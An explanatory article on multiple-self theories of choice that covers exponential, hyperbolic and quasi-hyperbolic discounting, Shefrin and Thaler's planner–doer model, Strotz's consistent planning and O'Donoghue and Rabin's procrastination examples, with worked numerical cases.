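# Multiple-self, planner–doer and intertemporal bargaining models of internal conflict

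## Why preferences reverse as a reward comes near

Multiple-self models are theories of choice that treat a person as several decision-makers instead of one. Economists and psychologists developed them to explain why people make plans, drop them when the time comes to act, and sometimes pay in advance for arrangements that will stop them from doing it again. A theory that gives each person one stable set of preferences has trouble explaining this behavior, because such a person would have no reason to abandon a good plan or to fear abandoning it. In some models the decision-makers are a far-sighted planner and a series of short-sighted doers, in others they are selves that succeed one another in time, and in others they are competing motives. Some theorists think one decision-maker is enough. All of these theories have to account for the way preferences reverse as a reward comes near.

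Suppose someone must choose on 1 February between seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, expect virtually everyone to pick the seven hours. If the choice is still open on 1 April, they expect most people to put the work off and accept the extra hour. The options are the same and still two weeks apart, so the only change is that the first date has arrived.

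That example rests on introspection, but researchers have found similar switches by recording both choices. Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008) describes a Dutch study in which people said which snack they would choose from an apple, a banana, a candy bar and a molasses waffle. About half named one of the fruits. A week later, with the snacks in front of them, 27% switched to the candy bar or the waffle, while over 90% of those who had intended to eat something unhealthy did so. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019) ran field experiments in two grocery delivery programmes and found substantial inconsistency between people's advance choices and their choices for immediate receipt.

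Some switching between foods may come from changes in appetite, since Read and van Leeuwen found in *Predicting Hunger* that people's current hunger significantly affected the snacks they chose for a future date. In these models, a preference reversal is a switch caused only by the passage of time, from a larger reward available later (the larger-later reward) to a smaller one available sooner (the smaller-sooner reward). In the April example, the smaller-sooner reward is seven free hours on 1 April and the larger-later reward is eight free hours on 15 April.

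The economist Robert Strotz gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). The paper opens with the lines of the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses has his crew bind him before they sail past the Sirens, so that the song cannot draw him onto the rocks. If he begs for release, they are to "tighten and add to my bonds". Ulysses knows beforehand what he will want, and he learns nothing new about the rocks when the singing starts. Strotz asked what would make an ordinary consumer behave this way when events turn out exactly as expected, and he traced the answer to how people discount the future.

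### Three ways to discount a delay

To discount a reward is to value it less because it lies in the future. The standard economic model, which Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, traces to Paul Samuelson's work of 1937, uses exponential discounting: each unit of delay reduces the reward's value by the same proportion. If A is the size of the reward, D the delay and δ (delta) a number between 0 and 1, the present value is

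V = A × δ^D

One example will serve for all the formulas. A person can have 60 units at a certain moment or 100 units one day later. The units measure utility, not money. Utility here means how good the reward is for the person when it comes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) stress this distinction in *Present Bias*. Someone who can borrow and save freely should take whichever stream of payments is worth most at market rates and then spend when she likes, so her choice between sums of money paid at different dates reveals little about her patience.

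Let D be the time left until the 60 becomes available. Its value is 60 × δ^D and the value of the 100 is 100 × δ^(D+1). Divide the value of the 100 by the value of the 60 and D cancels out:

(100 × δ^(D+1)) / (60 × δ^D) = (100/60) × δ

The ratio is the same a year ahead, a week ahead and at the moment of choice. If δ is above 0.6 per day, the person always prefers the 100, and if it is below 0.6, she always prefers the 60. An exponential discounter can be very impatient, but she is impatient from the start and never overrules an earlier plan. A review of the psychiatrist George Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with the writer John Cheever and his noon whiskey. On the standard view, if at noon Cheever prefers the whiskey to a productive evening, he prefers it at every other hour too. The reviewer says this is one reason standard utility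 theory seems to leave no role for a will.

Strotz proved that, if the discount depends on distance from the present, only exponential discounting keeps a person's plans consistent over time. A plan divides consumption among future dates according to their relative weights, so a person who reconsiders it will choose the same plan only if the relative weight of any two dates stays fixed as they approach. In Strotz's illustration, 1957 and 1958 must matter in the same proportion in 1957 as they did in 1956. That happens only when each extra unit of delay cuts the weight by a constant proportion, which is the exponential formula. Strotz called this the "harmony case" and saw no reason to think people are born discounting this way.

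Discounting can upset a plan only if it depends on how far away a reward is, rather than on its calendar date. Strotz imagined looking forward to champagne on 26 September. If he values it highly because that day is his birthday, the extra weight stays the same as the date approaches. If the weight depends on how far off the day is, it changes as the day gets closer. This difference did not appear in older theories because they held the present date fixed.

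Psychologists working with animals in the 1960s and 1970s proposed a different curve. Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward's value by a term that grows with delay:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here k sets how steeply value falls with delay. If k = 1 per day, then a week before the 60 becomes available, it is worth 60/8 = 7.5, and the 100, which is eight days off, is worth 100/9, or about 11.1. The person therefore plans to wait for the 100. At the moment of choice, the 60 is worth its full 60 and the 100, still a day away, is worth 100/2 = 50, so she takes the 60. The two values are equal when 60/(1 + D) = 100/(2 + D), where D is the number of days until the smaller reward. This gives D = 0.5, so both rewards are worth 40 half a day before the smaller one is available, and after that the smaller one is worth more.

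Preferences reverse because the discount rate falls as the delay grows. Under hyperbolic discounting, the rate at a delay D is k/(1 + kD). With k = 1 and D in days, the rate is 100% per day for a reward about to arrive and 12.5% per day for one a week away. Waiting an extra day for the reward of 100 therefore reduces its value only slightly when the choice is a week away, but halves it at the moment of choice.

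Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also called beta-delta discounting, gets a reversal from a simpler formula. It keeps the exponential δ and adds one extra penalty, β (beta), on everything that is not immediate:

V = A if D = 0, and V = β × δ^D × A if D > 0

The weights on successive periods are therefore 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used this function in 1968 to model altruism between generations. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took it from them and applied it to conflict within one person. He proves that it produces inconsistency by comparing two neighbouring future periods. Viewed from today, β applies to both periods, so moving a reward from tomorrow to the day after multiplies its value by δ alone. Tomorrow, β will apply only to the later period, so the same delay will multiply the reward's value by βδ.

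With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the 60 is worth 30 in advance and the 100 is worth 50. At the moment of choice, the 60 is worth 60 and the 100 is still worth 50, so the person switches to the 60 even though she does no long-run discounting. A much milder penalty on delay would reverse the choice about the April job. If δ is 1 and the unpleasantness is proportional to the hours, anyone with β below 7/8 will postpone the work when 1 April arrives, because eight hours of later work then count for less than seven hours of immediate work.

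| Discounting | Value of the 60 and the 100 a week ahead | Value at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 28.7 and 43.0 | 60 and 90 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | 0.47 and 0.39 | 60 and 50 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 7.5 and 11.1 | 60 and 50 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 1 | 30 and 50 | 60 and 50 |

Three of these four people take the 60, and at that moment they value the rewards identically. So taking the smaller reward does not show that a person is internally divided. She may be the consistently impatient exponential discounter, who wanted the 60 all along and would be baffled if a friend tried to restrain her. Only her earlier preference distinguishes her from the other two.

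Present bias is the general name for giving immediate rewards and costs more weight than constant discounting implies. The idea is older than the formulas. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) quote the nineteenth-century economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who came close to describing β in words. He saw a strong difference between an enjoyment available at this very moment and one that is not, but little or no difference between two enjoyments that are both far away.

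O'Donoghue and Rabin also argue for present bias without relying on an observed reversal. Suppose Johnny cares 1% more about his utility today than tomorrow. If he discounts exponentially, a year's delay leaves 0.99^365 of a reward's value, or about 0.026, so he cares some forty times as much about now as about a year from now, which nobody does. A constant discount rate low enough to be believable over years allows almost no impatience over days, and people plainly have some. This is evidence against the exponential curve, but it doesn't show which curve should replace it, and researchers still dispute that.

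### Seeing the switch coming

The formulas describe what a person wants at each moment, but a good deal of her behaviour also depends on what she expects to want later. A naive agent believes her future preferences will match her present ones, so a week ahead she plans to choose the 100, takes no precautions, and then chooses the 60. A sophisticated agent correctly foresees that her preferences will reverse. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat these as extremes and think real people show elements of both. People show sophistication when they guard against their own later spending by joining a Christmas club, a savings account that locks money away until December. They show naivety when they have failed to quit smoking many times and are sure they will manage it tomorrow.

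A sophisticated agent may precommit, which means limiting her later options in advance so that a change of mind has no effect. Strotz wrote that she can either make the later choice irrevocable or arrange a penalty for misbehaving later. He admitted to doing this himself by having his university pay his salary over twelve months instead of nine, which meant giving up interest.

In the running example, the hyperbolic discounter values the 100 at 11.1 and the 60 at 7.5 a week ahead. If she knows that she will otherwise take the 60, she should be willing to give up as much as 3.6 units now to have it removed. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter should be willing to give up as much as 20. A fine for taking the 60 would also work for either of them. Any immediate fine above 10 is enough, because the 60 leads by only 10 at the moment of choice. But the hyperbolic discounter has to arrange this more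 than half a day ahead. After that she prefers the 60, and she would no longer accept the fine or give up anything to have the 60 removed. When no such device is available, Strotz's sophisticated agent can still choose the best plan among those she will actually follow, a strategy he called consistent planning.

### Purposes that change and purposes that conflict

The person in the example feels no inner conflict, wanting the 100 wholeheartedly on Monday and the 60 just as wholeheartedly the following Monday. But people can also eat a second slice of cake while wishing they would stop. Shefrin and Thaler thought that an account of changing preferences left this kind of conflict out, and they drew on a 1969 book by Donald McIntosh, which described two situations that ordinary utility theory cannot handle. In the first, discontinuity of purpose, a person's preferences change over time. In the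 second, incoherence of purpose, the person is in conflict at a single moment, under the influence of more than one set of preferences. McIntosh held that the idea of self-control is paradoxical unless the psyche contains more than one "energy system", each with some independence from the others.

Shefrin and Thaler object that Strotz modelled only discontinuity. He wrote of an "intertemporal tussle", but in his equations the opposing parties are never present at the same time. Whoever is in charge at a given date acts on that date's preferences. The objection is fair as a description, but Strotz's model can still explain why Ulysses wants the ropes. He foresees that his preferences will change, and he need not feel any conflict when he gives the order. The model cannot represent the effort of resisting a temptation while it is present, and later theorists disagree about whether a theory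 needs to. Nearly half a century later, Shefrin still draws the same distinction. He describes the successive-selves approach as effectively a one-system theory, in which people deliberate quickly and without effort, and contrasts it with two-system models of simultaneous conflict.

The distinction also affects which self can speak for the person, because precommitment favors the earlier preference over the later one. Shefrin and Thaler describe a man who at three in the afternoon prefers fish for dinner but at dinner time always prefers meat. He shops at three, knowing that his preference will change, and it isn't at all clear that he should buy fish. Another man orders too much whenever he is hungry and can smell the kitchen, but would order the right amount if he telephoned at three. Ordering early seems reasonable for him because he regards his evening preference as a distortion. Both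 men foresee a change of preference, but only the second has a reason to think his earlier preference is right, and that reason does not come from the discount curve.

Strotz met the same difficulty when he asked at which date a person should have sovereignty over his own affairs. He doubted that the question had an answer, since "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". The question becomes practical when someone else has to decide which instruction to follow. Suppose a friend is holding both rewards. Last week the woman in the example told him to give her the 100 and not the 60, but now she is asking for the 60. Ulysses' crew faced a similar choice when he demanded to be untied after ordering them to keep him bound.

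The friend needs an authoritative will, meaning a standpoint within her whose verdict others have reason to treat as her own decision when she is in conflict. That standpoint would need a claim to consideration that does not depend on when she consults it, and a ground for overruling her other wishes that she herself could recognise. Coming first does not qualify a standpoint for this role, as the man with the fish shows. Nor does having control at the moment of action, because then every lapse would count as a considered decision and nobody could be weak-willed. It is hard to see where such a standpoint would be if her purposes are only discontinuous, since she never holds last week's preference and today's at the same time. If her purposes are incoherent, she holds both preferences at once for at least a moment, and one might have the standing to overrule the other.

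In the planner–doer model, the planner is the natural candidate to rank above the other parts of the person, as the only part that cares about her whole life. In the theory of successive selves, each self controls its own period and none ranks above the rest. Ainslie's bargaining theory starts from reversals over time, and in it present motives and expected future ones build the will together, as each choice becomes a precedent for the next. In single-agent theories, there is one person throughout, and she either loses some utility by resisting temptation or holds to a plan because she has reason to.

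## A planner who manages a series of doers

Hersh Shefrin and Richard Thaler wanted a model in which a person could resist a temptation while feeling it, and they borrowed its structure from the business firm. Their theory, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1981, treats a person who lives for T periods as an organisation with T + 1 members. Each period has its own doer, who controls what the person consumes in that period, and a single planner is present throughout. Unlike Strotz's successive selves, the planner and the current doer exist at the same time, so they can conflict. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) credits Shefrin and Thaler with the first dual-self model of self-control in *Richard H. Thaler*, its background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize in economics.

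The doer in period t gets satisfaction Z_t(c_t) from consuming the amount c_t. More consumption always means more satisfaction, though each further unit adds less than the one before, and nothing else matters to the doer. The planner consumes nothing itself. Its preferences are

V(Z_1, Z_2, ..., Z_T)

so it cares about consumption only through the satisfaction that the doers get from it. All of them depend on one lifetime budget,

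c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_T ≤ Y

where Y is the person's total income over all periods. Shefrin and Thaler leave out interest to keep the algebra simple, and they assume that the person can borrow freely against future pay.

The doers conflict because they share one budget, so anything one of them consumes is lost to the rest. Doer 1 moves first. Its utility rises with every unit it spends and does not depend on what later doers consume. If its own income is y_1, it therefore borrows the remaining Y − y_1, spends the whole of Y, and leaves nothing for them. Shefrin and Thaler made the doers completely selfish because this extreme case is the easiest to analyse, but the model requires only that each doer value current consumption relatively more than the planner does.

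The doers hold the money. If the planner held it instead, it would choose the consumption plan that maximises V within the budget. Shefrin and Thaler use McIntosh's term external autonomy for this outcome, the best a person could do for herself without inner conflict. Internal autonomy is the best she can do while some conflict remains, and how close it comes to external autonomy depends on the planner's means of controlling the doers.

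### Rules and guilt

The planner can influence a doer in two ways. It can impose a rule that changes what the doer is able to do. For example, the person might buy an annuity that pays a fixed amount each period, or refuse ever to borrow. The planner can also change what the doer wants, which Shefrin and Thaler represent with a parameter θ (theta) that they suggest thinking of as guilt. The doer's satisfaction becomes Z_t(c_t, θ_t). When θ is zero, the doer is unrestrained. As θ rises, the doer gets less satisfaction from any given amount of consumption and less from each additional unit, until at some level of spending it no longer wants more. Shefrin and Thaler assume that guilt always lowers the doer's satisfaction, which excludes the case where the doer is content with less consumption and also happier. Because V depends on the doers' satisfaction, guilt leaves the planner worse off too.

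Suppose a worker earns 62.5 units in each of two years, so that Y = 125. Each doer gets satisfaction Z = 2√c from spending c, and the planner adds the two, so V = Z_1 + Z_2. Without control, doer 1 borrows next year's pay and spends all 125 units. The planner would prefer an even split. A ban on borrowing produces one, because doer 1 can then spend only this year's pay, which leaves next year's for doer 2.

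Now suppose that the worker cannot enforce such a ban and has to rely on guilt. Let guilt take away θ units of satisfaction for every unit that doer 1 consumes:

Z_1 = 2√c_1 − θc_1

Doer 1 stops spending where another unit would add nothing, which is where 1/√c_1 = θ, or c_1 = 1/θ². Doer 2 needs no guilt, since nobody comes after it. The planner raises θ until the loss it suffers from doer 1's lower satisfaction equals the gain it gets from doer 2's higher satisfaction. This is the marginal condition, and for two periods it reads

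−∂Z_1/∂θ = (dZ_2/dc_2) × (−dc_1/dθ)

The left side is the satisfaction doer 1 loses from a little more guilt. The right side is the consumption that the guilt frees, multiplied by the satisfaction doer 2 gets from each extra unit. The solution is θ = 0.2, with 25 units for doer 1 and 100 for doer 2. As a check, raising θ by 0.001 lowers doer 1's satisfaction by 0.025 and its consumption by about 0.25 units. Each of those units adds 0.1 to doer 2's satisfaction, so doer 2 gains the same 0.025.

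| Arrangement | Doer 1 consumes | Doer 2 consumes | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 125 | 0 | 22.4 |
| Guilt, θ = 0.2 | 25 | 100 | 25.0 |
| Ban on borrowing | 62.5 | 62.5 | 31.6 |

Guilt is only slightly better than no control here, and it makes the worker save far more than the planner would ideally want. Guilt halves the satisfaction doer 1 gets from what it consumes, so the planner does better by moving money to the year when the worker will enjoy it more. Mild guilt is worse than none, because until θ reaches about 0.09, doer 1 still spends all 125 units but enjoys them less. Both results depend on the assumption that guilt is proportional to spending, but they fit the familiar unhappiness of people who feel bad about their spending and carry on with it.

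Shefrin and Thaler describe a guilty doer as losing both because it consumes less and because it enjoys each unit less. For a small increase in guilt, only the reduced enjoyment matters, because a doer already consuming its preferred amount loses almost nothing by consuming slightly less. When there are more than two periods, later doers gain because they have more money and the planner needs less guilt to control them.

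In the same example, the worker could give up nearly 47 of her 125 units to have the borrowing ban enforced and still do as well as she does with guilt, since an even split of the remaining 78 gives a total satisfaction of 25. Under standard consumer theory, she should pay nothing for the ban, because removing an option can never make a consumer better off. Shefrin and Thaler thought that this willingness to pay for a rule explained Christmas clubs, which for many years paid savers no interest.

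But rules also have drawbacks. If the worker's roof starts to leak this year, a strict ban on borrowing keeps her from repairing it. Strotz had already observed that people will give something up to keep their options open when the future is uncertain. Shefrin and Thaler add that outside enforcement may be expensive or impossible to find, partly because legitimate exceptions are hard to define in advance. When someone enforces a rule on herself, the rule loses most of its value if the doer gets to decide whether today is an exception. Shefrin and Thaler therefore expect workable personal rules to be simple and to have few exceptions, or none.

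### The loan officer

Shefrin and Thaler support the model with a comparison to a small bank. The owner decides on loans herself. Applicants fill in a form, and a scoring program uses it to estimate their probability of default. She can also interview them, which takes longer but may reveal something the form does not, such as nervousness at a particular question. The scoring program represents a rule, and the interview represents discretion. She interviews applicants as long as the better decisions earn more than the interviews cost.

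Then she hires an employee to handle the loans. He judges applicants as well as she does, but she may now be better off abolishing the interviews. He doesn't keep the profits, so he may become careless or lazy, or approve loans dishonestly. The owner knows what the employee should do but can't be sure he will do it. Shefrin and Thaler think a person with a self-control problem is in the same position with herself.

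Agency costs are the profits a firm loses because not everyone in it shares the owner's goals. Shefrin and Thaler equate these costs with the gap between external and internal autonomy. For the worker who relies on guilt, the gap is 31.6 − 25, or 6.6 units of satisfaction.

A bank owner can give the employee some discretion without trusting him completely or leaving everything to the program. She can let him overrule the score only when an applicant is close to the cut-off, bar him from deciding on loans to his friends and relatives, recheck a random sample of his interviews, or tie his pay to the loan department's profits. Shefrin and Thaler find individuals using similar methods on themselves. A payroll savings plan sets a minimum and leaves the person free to save more. Members of Weight Watchers, a diet club, record everything they eat. Some college basketball players who had already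 signed professional contracts asked for a clause that would pay them $10,000 as soon as they graduated, so that part of the reward for studying would come soon enough to influence them. Academics agree to speak at a conference so that they will have to write the paper. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, but his crew needed their hands for rowing, so he put wax in their ears, which removed the temptation without restricting what they could do.

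Thaler and Shefrin regard this correspondence as strong support for their model. It shows that people try to manage their own future conduct, but it is weaker evidence for a planner, because Strotz's sophisticated consumer would also buy an annuity or sign a contract with a graduation bonus. That consumer has to arrange such things in advance, whereas guilt and effort work at the moment of temptation and require some part of the person to oppose the current doer.

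The model also predicts that people with a compulsory pension will not cut their other saving by the full amount, because the pension saves money without requiring willpower. In 1978 Shefrin and Thaler cited a study by Phillip Cagan, who found that members of the Consumers Union with pensions saved more in other ways, and a reanalysis by Alicia Munnell, who found no significant change in other saving. They admitted that people with a taste for saving may choose employers who offer pensions, and that standard theory made no clear prediction to compare with theirs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 2014 study by Raj Chetty and colleagues as later support. The prediction has held up well, but the same result would occur without any inner struggle if workers never looked at their pension contributions.

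### Mental accounts and habits

In the original model, all of a person's money is in one pot. Standard saving theory makes the same assumption, and Thaler illustrates how strange it is with a story about winning $300 in a football betting pool. He was deciding whether to spend it on champagne or on dinner and a play in New York when his son, who had studied the life-cycle theory of saving, congratulated him on being able to raise his lifetime consumption by $20 a year. According to that theory, a person adds up her income, assets and future earnings and spreads the total over her life, so the source of a dollar makes no difference.

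Shefrin and Thaler (1988), in *The Behavioral Life-Cycle Hypothesis*, dropped the assumption that households treat all wealth as interchangeable. In their revised theory, a household keeps separate mental accounts for the pay it receives now, the assets it already owns and the money it expects to earn later. It is most tempted to spend its present pay and least tempted to spend its future earnings. Shefrin (2020), in *Unfinished business*, describes temptation and mental accounting as the parts missing from the 1981 model.

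The accounts matter because of what they do to the cost of willpower. In his 2025 chapter, Shefrin writes the doer's satisfaction, after the planner has restrained it, as ordinary satisfaction minus a penalty for restraint. With some of his constants set to simple values, the formula is

Z = ln(c) − φ(m − c)²

Here m is the most that the doer could spend from the accounts open to it, and φ (phi) sets how costly restraint is. The penalty is zero if the doer spends everything available, and it rises at an increasing rate as the doer spends less. Suppose someone has $4,000 of monthly pay and $20,000 in savings, and the planner wants her to spend $3,000 this month. She has to hold back $1,000 if she regards the savings as closed, but $21,000 if she treats her pay and savings as one pot. With the same φ, the penalty is 441 times as large in the second case.

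So a choice that looks like bad arithmetic may be a cheap form of self-control. In their 1978 paper, Shefrin and Thaler had already puzzled over passbook loans, in which people borrow against their own savings at a higher interest rate than the savings earn, though withdrawing the money would be cheaper. But nothing obliges a saver to replace money she withdraws, whereas the loan has a repayment schedule. Academics provide some evidence too, since they can often choose, as Strotz did, to have nine months' salary spread over twelve. *The Behavioral Life-Cycle Theory Of Consumer Behavior* reports survey answers about this choice that strongly contradict the standard theory and fit the behavioural one better.

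Shefrin's chapter also adds an entry fee, a fixed loss of satisfaction that a person suffers when she breaks into an account she had kept closed. She will therefore either leave the account alone or take a substantial amount from it. Someone who pays off her credit card every month does not leave one dollar unpaid, because an extra dollar of spending isn't worth the discomfort of having borrowed. If she does borrow, she is likely to borrow a lot. The fee lets the model explain why a small lapse can turn into a large one. But a theory with adjustable fees, accounts and willpower effort is harder to refute than one with a single budget.

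Shefrin's most recent change is to place the two parts in the two-system framework that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous, in which System 1 is fast, automatic and nearly effortless and System 2 is slow and deliberate. The doers belong to System 1 and the planner to System 2. Shefrin also assigns the rules to System 1. The planner selects a rule such as "don't dip into capital", and habit then enforces it without further thought. When no habit or outside limit is in place, the planner falls back on willpower, which is tiring. On this view, much of a prudent person's good behaviour comes from habits that seldom leave an account open to impulsive spending, rather than from reason overcoming impulse.

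This also limits the planner, which can use only rules that habit can enforce. A later model by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, which they describe as in the spirit of the planner–doer theory, likewise subtracts a cost of self-control from immediate satisfaction.

### Whether the planner speaks for the person

The best reason to treat the planner as the person's own voice is that it alone weighs the satisfaction of both doers. Each doer considers only its own year, so neither can fairly judge how to divide 125 units between the two. The planner counts doer 1's pleasure as well as doer 2's, which is why it stopped at θ = 0.2 in the example. More guilt would have left more money for doer 2, but doer 1 would have lost more satisfaction than doer 2 gained. A planner that valued saving for its own sake would have imposed more guilt.

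Yet taking every doer into account does not settle how much each should count. The planner in the example gave the two doers equal weight. A planner that gave doer 2 half as much weight would want to divide the same 125 units into 100 and 25. It would also consider both years and need to restrain doer 1, who would otherwise spend everything. The planner in Shefrin's restatement can have unequal weights, since it discounts the satisfaction of later doers. The model does not determine which of these planners the worker has.

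The comparison with the bank makes this easy to overlook. Agency costs are losses measured by the owner's goals, which set the standard because she owns the bank. The employee may have enjoyed his long lunches, but nobody expects her to count his enjoyment as a benefit to the firm. No part of a person owns the others in this way, but Shefrin and Thaler gave the planner the owner's role in their analogy, and it has been treated as the principal ever since.

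The model assumes the planner's authority but cannot justify it. Shefrin and Thaler used the man who prefers fish at three and meat at dinner to argue, against Strotz, that an earlier preference should bind a later one only if it is also, in some sense, right. The same test applies to the planner. V requires the man's planner to care about how much satisfaction the doer at dinner will get. If that doer would enjoy meat more, the planner should buy meat, unless eating fish would benefit some later doer. The preference for fish does not become the planner's merely because the man has it early and in a calm moment. A modeller could rewrite V to rank fish first regardless, but the planner would then choose fish only because the modeller had assumed that ranking.

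In reply, Shefrin and Thaler point out that Strotz trusted people to decide today how much to save a couple of years from now, and worried only about decisions in which an immediate satisfaction comes at the expense of the future. Nothing in his model justified this distinction, so they concluded that he was making his own value judgment. They wrote that completing the theory only requires the individual in the model to share that judgment. The man who orders too much in restaurants shares it, and so does a patient in a passage they quote from Böhm-Bawerk. The patient cannot refuse a cigar that his doctor has forbidden, even though he knows that the harm is greater than the pleasure.

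This is a good reply for people like these. It bases the planner's authority on what a person thinks of her own impulses, which other people can ask her about, and it rightly gives the man with the fish no reason to overrule his dinner-time self. But it is hard to say who in the model shares the judgment. A doer can't, since it has no opinion about anything outside its own period. If the planner does, its authority rests on its approval of itself. The judgment seems to belong to the whole person, but the model divides her entirely into a planner and doers.

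A person's beliefs while she is tempted would be some evidence of whether she shares the judgment. In the earlier example, a friend is holding both rewards. If the woman asks for the 60 while admitting that she is making a mistake, he has some reason to keep holding it. If she says she has thought about it and now considers the 60 the better choice, the planner–doer model allows him to conclude that only a doer is speaking, but gives him no way to find out whether that is true.

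## Successive selves playing a game with no one in charge

Strotz, whose model has no planner, compared a person to a family of brothers who live off an estate. Each brother cares about his own welfare and, to varying degrees, about that of the others. The oldest divides each year's proceeds, and everyone knows that one brother will die each year, starting with the oldest. If the brother in charge expects his successor to have different favourites, he can set up an irrevocable trust. He can also give his own favourites extra now, because they will be out of favour later.

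The brothers represent a person's successive selves, and the trust represents precommitment. Nobody in the story corresponds to the planner, since no father outlives the brothers to judge the division on behalf of the whole family. Strotz could not see what a detached view of the family's wishes would be.

In the theory that grew out of this comparison, each self controls one period and chooses what is best according to its own preferences. It cannot dictate what later selves do, but it cares about what happens in their periods and can try to predict their choices. Economists therefore analyse the selves as players in a game.

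### The best plan that later selves will follow

Under consistent planning, the current self rules out every plan that its successors would abandon and picks the best of the rest. Suppose a woman has 120 units of money to spend over three years and earns no interest on it. Spending c in a year gives her satisfaction of ln c, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Her β is 0.5 and her δ is 1.

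In year 1, she gives the three years weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With logarithmic satisfaction, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights, into 60, 30 and 30. But in year 2, she will give that year a weight of 1 and year 3 a weight of 0.5. Her year-2 self will therefore spend two-thirds of whatever money is left, so if 60 remains, she will spend 40 in year 2 and leave 20 for year 3.

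Unless she can bind herself, she cannot have 60, 30 and 30. To find the best plan she can have, she works backwards. The year-3 self will spend whatever is left, and the year-2 self will spend two-thirds of its inheritance. The year-1 self takes both facts as given and chooses its own spending, c_1, to maximise

ln c_1 + 0.5 × ln(⅔ × (120 − c_1)) + 0.5 × ln(⅓ × (120 − c_1))

The answer is c_1 = 60, so the consistent plan is 60, 40 and 20. A naive person would spend the same amounts, but her spending in year 2 would surprise her. Shefrin presents a general version of this case and shows that foresight can change first-period spending with other satisfaction functions. The first self may save more to make up for its successor's extravagance, or save less because the successor would waste the money.

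Strotz wrongly thought that a consistent planner would behave like an exponential discounter whose rate matched the slope of her true discount curve at the present moment, so the rest of the curve would not matter. Robert Pollak gave a counterexample in 1968. A self that thinks ahead has to consider the whole future, as the woman does when she spends half her money in year 1 because the weights on the later years add up to 1.

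In Pollak's work with Edmund Phelps on generations, the players were different people, and no one could be in charge of them all. When Laibson moved the game inside one person, he gave her a partial means of control. She can own an illiquid asset, which she must start to sell one period before she receives the money. In the example, the year-1 self could spend 60, leave 30 in cash and put 30 into the asset. The year-2 self could order a sale immediately, but because the money wouldn't arrive until year 3, it would spend only the 30 in cash, and the year-1 self would get the plan it wanted.

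This works only if nobody will lend against the asset. If a bank offers an advance, the year-2 self borrows 10 and spends 40. Laibson suggested that financial innovation may have lowered American saving by making assets easier to turn into cash. The economist Peter Maxted, whom Shefrin quotes, concludes that an illiquid asset does not limit people's spending as long as they can still borrow elsewhere, and that present bias alone therefore gives them no reason to want one.

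### One report and four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin study a simpler game, in which a person has to do something exactly once. Suppose she must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. She values the four films, in order, at 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so she only has to weigh the films she would miss. Each Saturday she can write or wait, but she cannot commit to a later date. If she hasn't written the report before the fourth Saturday, she must write it then.

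A time-consistent person, with β = 1, writes the report in week 1 and misses the film worth 3. If β is 0.5, missing a future film counts for only half its value. A naive person with this β assumes she will be time-consistent from next week on. In week 1, she compares losing 3 now with losing 2.5 by missing the second film, and waits. In week 2, she compares 5 with 4 and waits again. In week 3, she compares 8 with 6.5 and waits once more. She writes the report in week 4 and misses the film she most wanted to see.

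The sophisticated person starts from the end:

1. In week 4, she would have to write, at a cost of 13.
2. In week 3, writing would cost 8, and leaving it until week 4 would count as 6.5. The week-3 self would wait.
3. In week 2, she therefore knows that waiting means writing in week 4. Writing now costs 5 and waiting counts as 6.5, so the week-2 self writes.
4. In week 1, she knows that the week-2 self will write. Writing now costs 3 and waiting counts as 2.5, so she waits.

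She writes in week 2. The week-3 self never has to decide anything, but the week-2 self writes only because it expects that the week-3 self would put off writing. If it trusted the week-3 self to write, it would wait, as the naive person does.

Foresight does harm when the reward is immediate. Suppose she has a coupon for one of the four films and cannot afford to see another. In week 3, she would use it, because she prefers 8 now to half of 13. Her week-2 self knows this and would use the coupon then, preferring 5 now to half of 8. Her week-1 self knows that too, prefers 3 now to half of 5, and goes to the worst film. A naive person waits until week 3 because she is wrongly sure she will hold out for the best film.

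In a third case, she acts earlier than even a time-consistent person would. She must write a paper over a weekend, and it will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday night and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday. The televised sport she would miss is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. On Friday, she would most like to write on Saturday, which she values at 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 8 = 5. But on Saturday, she would value writing that day at only 9 − 8 = 1 and waiting until Sunday at 9 − 6.5 = 2.5, so she would wait. On Friday she can therefore choose only between writing that night, worth 6 − 3 = 3, and writing on Sunday, worth 2.5, so she writes on Friday.

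| Task | Time-consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, missing one film | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 2 |
| Coupon, seeing one film | Week 4 | Week 3 | Week 1 |
| Weekend paper | Saturday | Sunday | Friday |

O'Donoghue and Rabin call the Friday result "preemptive overcontrol". Because of it, we can't safely infer a person's bias from her timing, since someone who finishes early may be guarding against her own delay. They prove that in this model a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences.

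They also prove that a very small bias can cause severe losses. In one example, β = 0.95 and a reward grows by 5% a week for 52 weeks, ending at twelve times its starting value. Each sophisticated self expects the next one to take the reward. Waiting a week would multiply its value by 0.95 × 1.05, just below 1, so the first self takes it immediately. The naive person waits until week 51. If a cost grows at the same rate, the naive person postpones it 51 times and incurs twelve times the original cost, while the sophisticated person incurs it in week 2.

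### Plans that every self would reject

All of the woman's selves consider using her coupon in week 1 worse than seeing the best film. Her week-1 self gets 3 but would have valued the best film at 6.5, and her later selves have no coupon left to use.

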